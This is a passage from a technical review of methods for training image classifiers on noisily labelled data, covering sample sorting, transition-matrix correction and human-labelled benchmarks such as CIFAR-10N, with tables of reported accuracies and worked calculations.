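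The procedure in *DivideMix* needs regularisers to work. Under asymmetric noise, the networks quickly became overconfident during warm-up, so most images had losses near zero whether or not their labels were right. *DivideMix* therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions. The best weight for the loss on unlabelled images rose with the noise rate, from 0 at 20% to 50 at 90% on CIFAR-10, much as the theory predicts for other kinds of regularisation.

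Kang and colleagues added a simpler second stage to RegCE. After 100 epochs, they kept a label only if the network predicted that class for two augmented versions of the picture. They treated all other pictures as unlabelled and trained for another 200 epochs. The rule comes from *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2021).

A rough calculation shows why the quality of the first network matters. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of labels redrawn, 10,400 of the 50,000 labels are correct. A network that is right 47% of the time agrees with about 4,900 of those. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, it also agrees with about 210 wrong ones by chance, so 96% of the labels it keeps are correct. Under the same assumption, a network that is right 23% of the time keeps about 2,400 correct labels and 310 wrong ones. But if the better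 network had memorised 10% of the wrong labels, it would keep about 4,000 more of them, and little more than half of the labels it kept would be correct.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, Bai and colleagues' method of stopping the training of different layers at different times raised the first network's accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9%. The share of correct labels that the network kept rose from 75.2% to 81.0%, and about 95% of the kept labels were correct in both cases.

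The second stage changes the results most at high noise:

| Dataset | Noise | Plain cross-entropy | RegCE | RegCE with second stage | Gain from second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 88.5 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 59.3 | 77.4 | 93.5 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 60.6 | 74.8 | 80.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 23.0 | 47.1 | 66.4 | 19.3 |

With the second stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 3.3 points as noise rises from 20% to 80%, compared with 16.4 for RegCE alone. On CIFAR-100, the second stage halves the drop, to 14.1 points. Sorting the labels may not explain the whole improvement, because the second stage also adds mixup and 100 more epochs of training.

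Kang and colleagues report a 10-point lead over DivideMix on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, but their DivideMix figure of 56.4% comes from Bai and colleagues, who tested only one of its two networks. The DivideMix paper averages both networks' predictions and reports 60.2%.

### Weak augmentation to sort, strong augmentation to learn

Nishi and colleagues had reached 66.4% in the same setting two years earlier, but Kang and colleagues leave this result out of their comparison. Nishi and colleagues modified DivideMix, which uses the same augmented pictures to guess labels and to train. Their version estimates losses and guesses labels from weakly augmented pictures, then trains on new, strongly augmented versions. This doubles the number of times each picture passes through the network.

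The reasoning is that the two jobs need different things. Strong distortion blurs the difference in loss between correct and wrong labels, which spoils the sorting, but it helps during training. These are the best accuracies for each version:

| Pictures for sorting and guessing | Pictures for training | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The same pictures (DivideMix) | 96.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 31.5 |
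| Weak | New weak versions | 96.3 | 36.1 | 78.9 | 30.3 |
| Strong | The same pictures | 96.5 | 70.5 | 79.9 | 40.5 |
| Strong | New strong versions | 96.5 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 38.9 |
| Weak | New strong versions | 96.3 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 41.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the choice of augmentation hardly matters. At 90% noise, using weak augmentation to sort the samples and strong augmentation to train on them gives the best accuracy on both datasets. However, using new weakly augmented versions of the images more than halved DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is hard to explain and suggests that training is unstable at this noise rate. Nishi and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the exact ranking at 90% is uncertain.

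The idea also helps some older methods but not others. At 20% noise on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.0% for one method that weights labels by their loss, but lowered it from 26.2% to 25.6% for Co-teaching+, a sample-selection method.

### What regularising and sorting each contribute

Chen and colleagues built a method that uses both ideas, then removed its parts one at a time. They train on a blend of the given label and the networks' prediction, weighted by the probability that the label is correct, rather than discarding suspect labels. They use weak augmentation when sorting the examples and strong augmentation when training on them. The table gives best and last accuracy on CIFAR-10, with labels redrawn from all ten classes.

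| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.5 / 96.4 | 95.8 / 95.7 | 94.5 / 94.2 | 92.8 / 92.8 |
| Without strong augmentation | 92.6 / 92.5 | 88.1 / 72.7 | 65.3 / 36.5 | 48.7 / 24.3 |
| Equal weight for every label | 94.6 / 92.7 | 91.4 / 80.3 | 88.0 / 43.4 | 87.6 / 31.1 |

Without strong augmentation, the method's best accuracy at 80% noise is 65.3%, barely above the 62.9% that *DivideMix* reports for plain cross-entropy. Estimating which labels are wrong is of little use if the network has already started to memorise them. When every label gets the same weight, best accuracy falls much less, but last accuracy drops to 43.4%. Strong augmentation lets the network learn the true pattern, and the estimates stop it from later fitting the wrong labels. Chen and colleagues did not retune the reduced versions, so these drops may overstate how much each part matters.

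Most of a regularised network's mistakes are not copied from wrong labels, so a prediction that differs from a label is evidence against that label. Sorting makes it possible to act on one label and leave another alone, which no uniform regulariser can do. It is also gentler on rare examples. A correctly labelled picture of a hairless cat may lose its label if the network doesn't recognise the cat, but the picture stays in training and can regain the label once the network improves.

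The sorting in Chen and colleagues' method also gives an estimate of the noise rate. At the end of training, it marked 18%, 44%, 70% and 78% of the labels as probably wrong in the four settings; the true shares were 18%, 45%, 72% and 81%. Since the best strength of most regularisers depends on the noise rate, this estimate could help to choose that strength without clean labels.

Sorting is also limited because it depends on what the network has already learned. Chen and colleagues found that DivideMix, trained on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, fitted few of the wrong labels but replaced many of them with wrong guesses, which it then trained on. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, plain cross-entropy peaks at 10.1% accuracy, which gives any sorting method a poor start. Nishi and colleagues' best version reaches only 41.2%.

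## Methods that learn how labels are corrupted

Another family of methods keeps every label and models the pattern of mistakes, rather than judging labels one at a time as sorting methods do. If 30% of the cats in a dataset are labelled "dog", a network can allow for that without information about which cats are mislabelled. These methods represent the pattern as a transition matrix T, with a row for each true class and a column for each label.

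Training then has one extra step. The network predicts the probability of each true class, multiplying by T converts these probabilities into the probability of each label, and the loss compares the result with the picture's label. The network can therefore give a picture a high probability of being a cat and still account for some such pictures being labelled "dog". At test time the user drops T and uses the network's own prediction.

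Suppose the matrix for cats and dogs is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

so 30% of cats carry the label "dog" and 20% of dogs carry the label "cat". If the network gives a picture a 0.9 probability of being a cat, the predicted probability of the label "cat" is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. If 65% of similar pictures do carry that label, the prediction fits the data and training leaves it alone. Ordinary cross-entropy would have pulled the network's own prediction down to 0.65.

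An error in T causes an error in the estimated probability. If we wrongly take the first row to be (0.8, 0.2), the same data give 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.65, so p = 0.75, and the picture is still classified as a cat. But a blurry picture whose true probability of being a cat is 0.55 gets an estimate of 0.46 and is misclassified as a dog.

### Forward and backward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this procedure forward correction. For a picture with label k, the loss is

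$$-\log\sum_i T_{ik}\,p_i,$$

where p_i is the network's probability for true class i. They also define backward correction, which leaves the predictions alone and mixes the losses, using the inverse of T as weights. For the cat and dog matrix the inverse is

$$T^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.6\\-0.4&1.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected loss for a picture labelled "cat" is then 1.6 times the ordinary loss for "cat" minus 0.6 times the loss for "dog". For a picture labelled "dog", it is 1.4 times the loss for "dog" minus 0.4 times the loss for "cat". Since a real cat is labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, its average corrected loss equals the ordinary loss for "cat".

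With the right T, backward correction makes the average loss on noisy labels equal the ordinary loss on clean labels, whatever the network predicts. Forward correction guarantees only that the same predictions minimise both losses. Both results assume unlimited data, and forward correction also needs a network flexible enough to make those predictions.

Forward correction works better in practice, although its guarantee is weaker. The inverse matrix used in backward correction has negative entries, so the backward loss can be negative. For the picture with a 0.9 probability of being a cat, the label "cat" gives a loss of −1.21 and the label "dog" gives 3.18. The loss for "cat" falls without limit as the probability approaches 1, so training can keep lowering it by making the network more confident in the labels it is fitting. Forward correction compares the label with a valid set of probabilities,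 so its loss is never negative.

Both guarantees need T to have an inverse, but they don't need the correct label to be the most common one. A known T is therefore more powerful than any regulariser when asymmetric noise exceeds 50%, so that most trucks are labelled "automobile" and more data only reinforces the mistake. Patrini and colleagues tested this with residual networks on the CIFAR datasets, using the same crops, flips, batch normalisation and weight decay of 0.0001 for every loss. The asymmetric rates apply to the affected classes, which are five of the ten in CIFAR-10 and all of them in CIFAR-100. Accuracies are in per cent.

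| Dataset | Loss | Clean labels | 20% symmetric | 20% asymmetric | 60% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 53.6 |
| | Backward, true T | 90.1 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| | Forward, true T | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| | Forward, estimated T | 90.5 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | Cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.9 | 63.5 | 17.1 |
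| | Backward, true T | 68.5 | 55.1 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
| | Forward, true T | 68.8 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| | Forward, estimated T | 68.1 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 15.9 |

Each figure comes from a single run. On clean labels the true T changes nothing, so forward correction is the same as cross-entropy. The difference between 90.1% and 91.2% therefore gives an idea of how much results vary by chance, and the gains at 20% noise on CIFAR-10 are no bigger than that difference.

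The results differ in the last column, CIFAR-100 with 60% asymmetric noise. There, forward correction with the true T comes within half a point of its accuracy on clean labels, while cross-entropy loses 51 points. This noise moves 60% of each class's labels to the next class in a group of five related classes, so a label still narrows a picture down to two classes out of a hundred, and T shows which of the two is more likely.

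Under symmetric noise, by contrast, T adds little. The correct label is the most common one at any noise rate below the limit, so a network that learned the label probabilities perfectly would pick the right class without correction. Patrini and colleagues make a similar point, and expect correction to help mainly because real training sets are finite.

### Estimating T from noisy labels

Nobody hands a practitioner the true T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from anchor points, which are pictures that certainly belong to one class. A picture that is certainly a cat gets each label with exactly the probabilities in the cat row of T. Their procedure is:

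1. Train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. For each class, find the picture to which the network gives the highest probability of that label.
3. Use the network's label probabilities for that picture as the class's row of T.
4. Train again with the corrected loss.

The first network has to predict label frequencies accurately, which it doesn't do once it has memorised its labels. It then gives nearly every training picture a probability close to 1 for the label it carries, so the estimated T is close to the identity matrix and the correction has little effect. Anything that delays memorisation, including the standard regularisers, should therefore improve the estimate. Patrini and colleagues mostly used the picture at the 97th percentile of predicted probability for each class instead of the one with the highest, but this worked badly on CIFAR-100.

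The estimate failed completely on CIFAR-100 at 60% asymmetric noise, where forward correction scored 15.9%. Patrini and colleagues attribute this to high noise combined with only 500 pictures per class. A simpler explanation is that when 60% of the pictures in one class carry the next class's label, the picture with the highest probability of a given label belongs to the wrong class, so the procedure reads the wrong row for every class. More data would not fix this, because the noisy labels fit "60% of labels moved one class forward" and "40% moved one class back" equally well.

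The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Cats and dogs are the only classes there that swap labels in both directions, so the procedure should estimate two of the ten rows of T wrongly, and the network should misclassify most cats and dogs. Accuracy with the estimated T was 77.6%, about what a network would score if it did well on only the other eight classes.

Later methods try to avoid anchor points. T-revision starts from an estimate of T and learns small adjustments to it during training. Dual T, as Song and colleagues describe it, splits T into a product of two matrices that are each easier to estimate. Other methods estimate T from a small set of images with clean labels, which is more reliable but costs money.

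### Learning T along with the network

Instead of estimating T first, one can add it to the end of the network as an extra layer and train both together. However, different combinations of network and T can fit the data equally well. In the cat and dog example, a network that outputs 0.9 followed by the true T predicts the label "cat" with probability 0.65, but so does a network that has learned the noisy labels and outputs 0.65, followed by the identity matrix.

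One remedy is to penalise the trace of T, the sum of its diagonal entries. The identity matrix has a trace of 2 and the true T in the example has a trace of 1.5, so the penalty favours the true T. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, prove that this works under diagonal dominance, which requires each label to be more likely to come from its own class than from any other single class.

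The proof is short. Let C_jk be the probability that the network predicts class k for a picture of true class j, and let T̂ be the learned matrix. If the two together reproduce the noisy labels, then

$$T_{jj}=\sum_k C_{jk}\,\hat T_{kj}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of column j of T̂, and the largest entry in that column is T̂_jj. So every diagonal entry of T̂ is at least as large as the true one, and the true matrix has the smallest trace. In effect, the penalty selects the estimate with the least reliable labellers among those that could have produced the data.

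Tanno and colleagues learn a separate matrix for each annotator. They simulated four annotators for CIFAR-10: one who guesses at random some of the time, one who confuses similar categories, one who confuses neighbouring classes in the list, and one who has the class names systematically wrong. On average, 45% of their labels were correct. A 50-layer residual network, trained without augmentation, reached these accuracies:

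| Method | Four labels per picture | One label per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 52.3 | 36.0 |
| One matrix for all annotators | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| One matrix each, no trace penalty | 80.3 | 76.3 |
| One matrix each, with trace penalty | 81.2 | 77.7 |

A single matrix for all annotators adds 16.5 points with four labels per picture and 23.9 with one. Using a separate matrix for each annotator adds another 11.5 and 16.4 points respectively, but requires a dataset that records who gave each label. The trace penalty adds about a point, and on MNIST it helped more when the annotators were worse.

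Song and colleagues cite this paper for their statement that standard regularisers can generalise poorly under heavy noise, but it doesn't test that, because no experiment varies any of the four regularisers. The only relevant evidence is the plain network, which used weight decay and, according to the paper, overfitted "very quickly". A low score for one recipe without augmentation, on CIFAR-10 with one rather unusual kind of noise, can't show that the regularisers fail, let alone that their protection fades as noise rises.

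The paper also shows a limit of its own method. On MNIST, with five annotators who, when wrong, each replace a class with one particular wrong class, accuracy dropped steeply between a skill level of 30% correct and one of 25%. If two of the five happen to make the same replacement, that mistake accounts for 28% of the class's labels when annotators are 30% correct, and 30% when they are 25% correct. At the lower skill level the wrong label is therefore more common than the correct one, so diagonal dominance no longer holds, and every method in the comparison that relies on it fails.

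### Dropout inside the noise layer

Jindal and colleagues solve the same problem with a standard regulariser, dropout, which they apply to the input of the noise layer but not to the classifier. At each training step, dropout keeps each of the network's ten class probabilities with probability 0.1 and sets the rest to zero. If all ten are zero, which happens about a third of the time, the layer gives every label the same probability. This makes the noisy labels hard to fit exactly, and the layer learns a matrix closer to uniform than it would without dropout.

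They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and redrew 30%, 50% or 70% of the labels from all ten classes. The paper prints error rates under a heading that calls them accuracies. Converted, the accuracies are:

| Labels redrawn | Plain network | Noise layer | Noise layer with dropout | True T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70.2 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| 50% | 61.2 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
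| 70% | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 63.8 |

The gain over the plain network grows from 5.4 to 15.3 points as noise rises. Most of the gain comes from the noise layer, and dropout adds 1.6, 0.8 and 4.1 points at the three noise rates. The same network reached 79.5% accuracy on clean labels, so the gap to clean training widens from 3.9 to 12.5 points. The paper does not report how much results vary between runs. Accuracy barely changes between 50% and 70% noise, which suggests that the variation is considerable.

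Oddly, the learned matrix beat the true one at two of the three noise rates. Jindal and colleagues suggest that a pessimistic T, which overstates the noise, works better. They report average diagonal entries of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.45 at 30%, 50% and 70% noise. These entries should fall as the noise rises, so the paper very probably lists them in reverse order. If so, all three are well below the true values of 0.73, 0.55 and 0.37 at those noise rates.

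There is a plausible reason why pessimism might help. Take a cat labelled "truck". Under forward correction, a network that gives up a certain "cat" for a certain "truck" lowers its loss by

$$\log\frac{T_{\text{truck,truck}}}{T_{\text{cat,truck}}}.$$

With the true T at 70% redrawn labels, the reward for memorising a wrong label is at most log(0.37/0.07), or about 1.67. The pessimistic matrix, with a diagonal of 0.28, lowers that limit by a quarter, to about 1.25. Under ordinary cross-entropy the reward has no upper limit.

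Dropout in this position also builds in the assumption that wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes. When Jindal and colleagues spread them unevenly, the learned matrices still came out nearly uniform. On MNIST with 70% uneven noise, the method reached 75.4%, compared with 96.4% for the true T and 51.2% for the plain network. It had reached 96.9% with even noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10 with 70% uneven noise, all three did poorly, with the method at 37.0%, the true T at 36.1% and the plain network at 34.4%.

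### Why correction weakens as noise rises

These methods run into the same majority margin as everything else. For symmetric noise with c classes and margin m, the transition matrix is

$$T=m\,I+\frac{1-m}{c}\,J,$$

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The second term adds the same amount to every label, so all the information about the class passes through the first, and it shrinks by the factor m. (In the terms of linear algebra, m is the smallest eigenvalue of T.) Recovering the class probabilities means dividing by m again, which magnifies any error in the label probabilities by 1/m. With ten classes, and flips that always change the class, the factor is 1.3 at 20% noise, 2.25 at 50% and 9 at 80%.

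At 80% noise, a picture that is certainly a cat has a 0.20 probability of carrying the label "cat", and a picture equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes has a probability of 0.10. The difference between complete uncertainty and certainty is therefore only 0.10. If the network estimates the label probability as 0.17 instead of 0.20, the corrected probability of a cat falls from 1 to 0.73.

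Backward correction makes the magnification explicit. At 20% noise, it multiplies the loss for the given label by 1.26 and subtracts 0.03 times each of the other nine losses. At 80%, the weights are 8.2 and 0.8, so each wrong label affects the network's updates about eight times as strongly as under cross-entropy. Forward correction avoids these large weights, but its minimum still depends on the same division.

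T also gets harder to estimate. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, even someone who knew the true class of every training picture would see each wrong label only about 4 times per class, give or take 2. T has 10,000 entries for that dataset, and most of them would be off by roughly half their value. For CIFAR-10, T has 100 entries, and each wrong label would appear about 444 times per class, give or take 20. Nobody knows the true classes in practice, and the network used to estimate them is least accurate when noise is heavy. Song and colleagues also describe the estimation error as large at high noise rates.

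For years, researchers mostly blamed this estimation error when correction methods did badly. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving forward correction the exact T and training an 18-layer residual network on the CIFAR datasets for 800 epochs. The network still memorised the noisy labels. Its accuracy peaked early, above that of the uncorrected network, and then fell until the two were level.

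The guarantee concerns averages over many labels, whereas each training picture has just one. For a single picture with label k, the forward loss is smallest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce that label (the largest entry in column k of T). In the cat and dog example, cats are labelled "cat" with probability 0.7 and dogs with probability 0.2, so the loss for a picture labelled "cat" is smallest when the network predicts "cat". The same holds for "dog". A network flexible enough to fit every picture separately therefore learns to predict every given label, as it would with cross-entropy.

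Correction does slow the process down. Where cross-entropy pulls the prediction towards the label, forward correction pulls it towards a mixture,

$$q_i=\frac{T_{ik}\,p_i}{\sum_j T_{jk}\,p_j},$$

which is the probability of true class i given both the prediction and the label. Consider a picture that carries the label "dog" and has a 0.9 probability of being a cat. Cross-entropy pulls the cat probability towards 0, while forward correction pulls it towards 0.77, so the push is about seven times weaker. But the target moves with the prediction. As the cat probability drifts down, so does q, and the drift continues.

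Two further experiments by Feng and colleagues support this account, showing that T helps provided that something else prevents memorisation. In the first, forward correction improved steadily as they increased the number of independent noisy labels per CIFAR-10 picture from one to ten, and it approached the accuracy of a method that uses exact information about which labels are correct. In the second, they froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, which leaves little room to memorise. Forward correction then clearly beat uncorrected training, especially at high noise rates.

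### Comparisons on synthetic noise

This makes it important to ask how much regularisation each method had. The comparison in *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* is unflattering to forward correction. These are its accuracies with an estimated T under symmetric noise, with the difference from plain cross-entropy in brackets:

| Dataset | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
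|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 (+0.4) | 83.3 (+0.6) | 75.2 (−1.1) | 58.6 (−0.7) |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 (−1.9) | 50.1 (−2.4) | 39.4 (−3.9) | 17.2 (−5.8) |

On CIFAR-10 the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 correction is harmful, and the harm grows with the noise, as one would expect when estimating the 10,000 entries of a transition matrix from less and less information.

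In the same comparison, the regularised cross-entropy recipe beats forward correction by 18.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 29.9 on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise. The comparison is unfair because forward correction had none of the recipe's added regularisation. Kang and colleagues copied the forward correction results, like those of the plain baseline, from Yi and colleagues. The results show that the regularisers beat an estimated T used without them, but not what T would add to a well-regularised network.

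Feng and colleagues come closer to an answer by combining forward correction with mixup and self-supervised pretraining, which learns features from the pictures without any labels. One version, JEC, goes on to train the whole network on the noisy labels. The other, FEC, freezes the pretrained features and trains only the last layer. The accuracies under symmetric noise are:

| Dataset | Noise | Cross-entropy | Forward | Mixup | JEC | FEC |
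|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86.8 | 86.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 79.4 | 79.8 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 62.9 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 42.7 | 42.9 | 52.2 | 68.5 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 62.0 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 46.7 | 46.6 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 19.9 | 19.9 | 30.8 | 50.1 | 52.7 |
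| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 10.1 | 10.2 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 44.1 |

Forward correction alone is again indistinguishable from cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy figures match the best accuracies in *DivideMix*, so Feng and colleagues evidently copied the baselines too. Correction does far better with pretraining and mixup. On CIFAR-10, freezing the features lowers accuracy by 7.5 points at 20% noise and raises it by 7.1 points at 80%. This matches the pattern for weight decay and dropout, whose best strength rises with the noise.

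JEC's lead over mixup on CIFAR-10 grows from zero at 20% noise to 16.3 points at 90%. Either the pretraining or the correction could be the cause, because the table has no version with pretraining and mixup but without T.

In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the regularisers while keeping the correction fixed. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs with the true T, and repeated every run with five random seeds. For the last column, they added their own penalty, SPMR, without mixup or early stopping.

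| Dataset | Noise | Forward | With early stopping | With early stopping and mixup | With SPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% symmetric | 89.1 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% symmetric | 68.4 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% asymmetric | 87.5 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% symmetric | 54.7 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% symmetric | 24.9 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 31.8 |

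Early stopping and mixup together add 1.8 points to forward correction on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and 5.3 points at 80%. On CIFAR-100 they add 2.4 and 4.4 points. Ordinary regularisation therefore helps more at the higher noise rate, even when the network has a perfect model of the noise. The gains may have been larger with separate tuning for each setting, because the experimenters chose the mixup strength and stopping epoch only once, using 1,000 clean labels on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, and reused them everywhere.

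SPMR acts on pictures where the mixture q favours a class other than the label. It then pushes the network to score that class above its closest competitor, and pushes harder the further q's top class is ahead of the runner-up. With symmetric noise at a true rate t, this happens when the network finds another class more likely than the label by a factor of more than

$$\frac{(1-t)(c-1)}{t}.$$

With ten classes, the threshold is 36 at 20% noise and 2.25 at 80%. T therefore sets how readily the method overrules a label, with no retuning needed. A standard regulariser has no such adjustment, so its strength has to be retuned at each noise rate.

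The same experiments allow a rough comparison of the accuracy lost to an inaccurate T and to memorisation. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, forward correction scored 68.4% with the true T and 66.7% with one estimated by Dual T, a loss of 1.7 points. Early stopping alone recovered 3.6 points. At least in this setting, memorisation did more damage than the estimate, as Feng and colleagues argue. SPMR lost more from estimation, falling from 75.4% to 71.6%, because it also uses T to select which labels to overrule.

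This comparison has no plain cross-entropy run, so it again doesn't isolate the contribution of T. Results from other papers suggest that the contribution is small under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, where the two conventions for symmetric noise barely differ, SPMR reached 31.8% with the exact T, while regularised cross-entropy reached 47.1% without any information about the noise. Kang and colleagues' plain network, with none of their three added techniques, also reached 31.8%. The recipes differ in many ways, so the 15-point gap can't be attributed to any single difference, but it suggests that training well matters at least as much as knowing T.

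Under asymmetric noise, T contains information that regularisation cannot supply. At 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Li and colleagues found roughly 3,200 training pictures for which the mixture q and the network's own prediction favoured different classes. The class that T indicated was correct for 74.6% of them, and the network's own choice for 60.8%. Using the class that T indicated as the target, instead of the network's choice, raised test accuracy by 1.3 points, in all five runs.

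## Labels mislabelled by people and by the web

Real labelling mistakes don't follow a transition matrix exactly, because they depend on the image as well as its class. People mislabel a half-hidden truck far more often than a clear one, so the wrong labels fall on images that resemble each other, and a network can learn them as if they were a real pattern.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, created CIFAR-10N by paying 747 Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with three workers for each picture. The dataset has several sets of labels. A single worker's labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three lowers that to 9.0%. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, which raises the rate to 40.2%.

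If mistakes fell on pictures independently, 44% of pictures would have at least one wrong label, and a majority vote would leave at most 8.3% wrong. The actual figures are 40.2% and 9.0%, so mistakes do cluster on the same pictures, but only moderately. Carelessness also plays a part. In the worst set, the noise rate ranged from 30% to 59% between batches of 5,000 pictures, and Wei and colleagues suspect that some workers submitted poor labels on purpose.

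Each picture in CIFAR-100N has a label from one worker, and 40.2% of these labels are wrong. For most classes, workers mainly put mislabelled pictures into fewer than four other classes. For example, they confused about 20% of snakes and worms with each other. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is a wrong one. Some of the mistakes are debatable, such as labelling a man holding a flatfish "man" when the official label is "flatfish".

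Suppose that 27% of trucks are mislabelled "automobile". Under synthetic noise, the rate is the same for every kind of truck, so the majority margin is 0.46 for all of them. Now suppose instead that the mistakes affect 15% of clear trucks, which make up four fifths of the class, and 75% of half-hidden ones. The overall rate is still 27%, but the margin for half-hidden trucks is −0.5. A network that learns the labels' pattern perfectly will classify those trucks as automobiles. Regularisers can't prevent this, because they favour shared patterns.

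Forward correction can't either. If 27% of trucks and automobiles swap labels according to T, any mixture of the two classes is labelled "automobile" at most 73% of the time. Half-hidden trucks are labelled "automobile" 75% of the time, so the best fit is to predict "automobile" with certainty.

### Scores on the relabelled pictures

Wei and colleagues tested this difference by generating synthetic labels with the same transition matrices as the human ones. They trained a 34-layer residual network for 100 epochs and averaged five runs. The plain cross-entropy baseline already used weight decay of 0.0005, standard augmentation and very probably batch normalisation. T-revision adjusts an estimated transition matrix, T, during training. Label smoothing is a uniform regulariser that moves a little of each target's probability from the labelled class to the others. Accuracies are in per cent,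 and the second row averages the three single-worker sets.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy, synthetic labels | Cross-entropy, human labels | Forward | T-revision | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 92.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.7% | 91.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 86.7 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.8 |
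| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 56.7 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 55.8 |

Plain cross-entropy reached 92.9% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 labels. Human mistakes in 9% of the labels lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, nearly as much as synthetic mistakes in 40% of them, which lowered it by 6.2. With human mistakes, the network also became highly confident in wrong predictions on more of the training images. On CIFAR-100N, human labels lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than synthetic ones. This may be because much of the drop there comes from classes whose most common label is wrong, a pattern the synthetic labels copy.

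Forward correction gains between 0.5 and 2.1 points on these sets, and on the worst labels its gain is not much larger than the spread between cross-entropy runs. T-revision does better on CIFAR-10N but scores 3.9 points below cross-entropy on CIFAR-100N. It trails by the same amount on the original CIFAR-100 labels, so the deficit comes from the method, not the noise.

Label smoothing beats both methods on every CIFAR-10N set and needs no estimate of the noise. Its largest gain over cross-entropy is 5.1 points. It also gains about 1.9 points on clean labels but almost nothing on the synthetic labels, which suggests that something besides the loss differed between the runs.

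*Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* reports far higher scores, 94.8% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and 74.3% on CIFAR-100N. These include the semi-supervised second stage, so they don't show what the regularisers achieve alone. DivideMix's 92.6% and 71.1% don't show this either. Weight averaging alone is a fairer comparison for CIFAR-100N. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested it on a network of the same depth, and its accuracy peaked at 65.2%, 8 points above forward correction.

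### Animal-10N and Clothing1M

Animal-10N contains pictures of five pairs of similar animals, such as cat and lynx, or hamster and guinea pig. According to *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), its creators collected the pictures with search engines, and 15 students labelled 4,000 each after an hour of training. About 8% of the labels are wrong, compared with an estimated 38.5% in Clothing1M, which has 14 classes and took its labels from the text around product pictures.

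Kang and colleagues tested regularised cross-entropy on both datasets without the semi-supervised stage, using an 18-layer network and three runs.

| Method | Animal-10N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Forward correction | 83.7 | 71.2 |
| Regularised cross-entropy | 88.3 | 73.8 |

Regularisation adds 5.1 points on Animal-10N, removing 30% of the baseline's errors, and 2.9 points on Clothing1M, removing 10%. Forward correction adds at most half a point. On CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise, regularisation removes 55% of the errors. Kang and colleagues again copied the baselines from Yi and colleagues. The choice of network matters about as much as the method, and plain cross-entropy scores only 79.4% on Animal-10N with the 19-layer VGG network that *SELC* (2022) uses.

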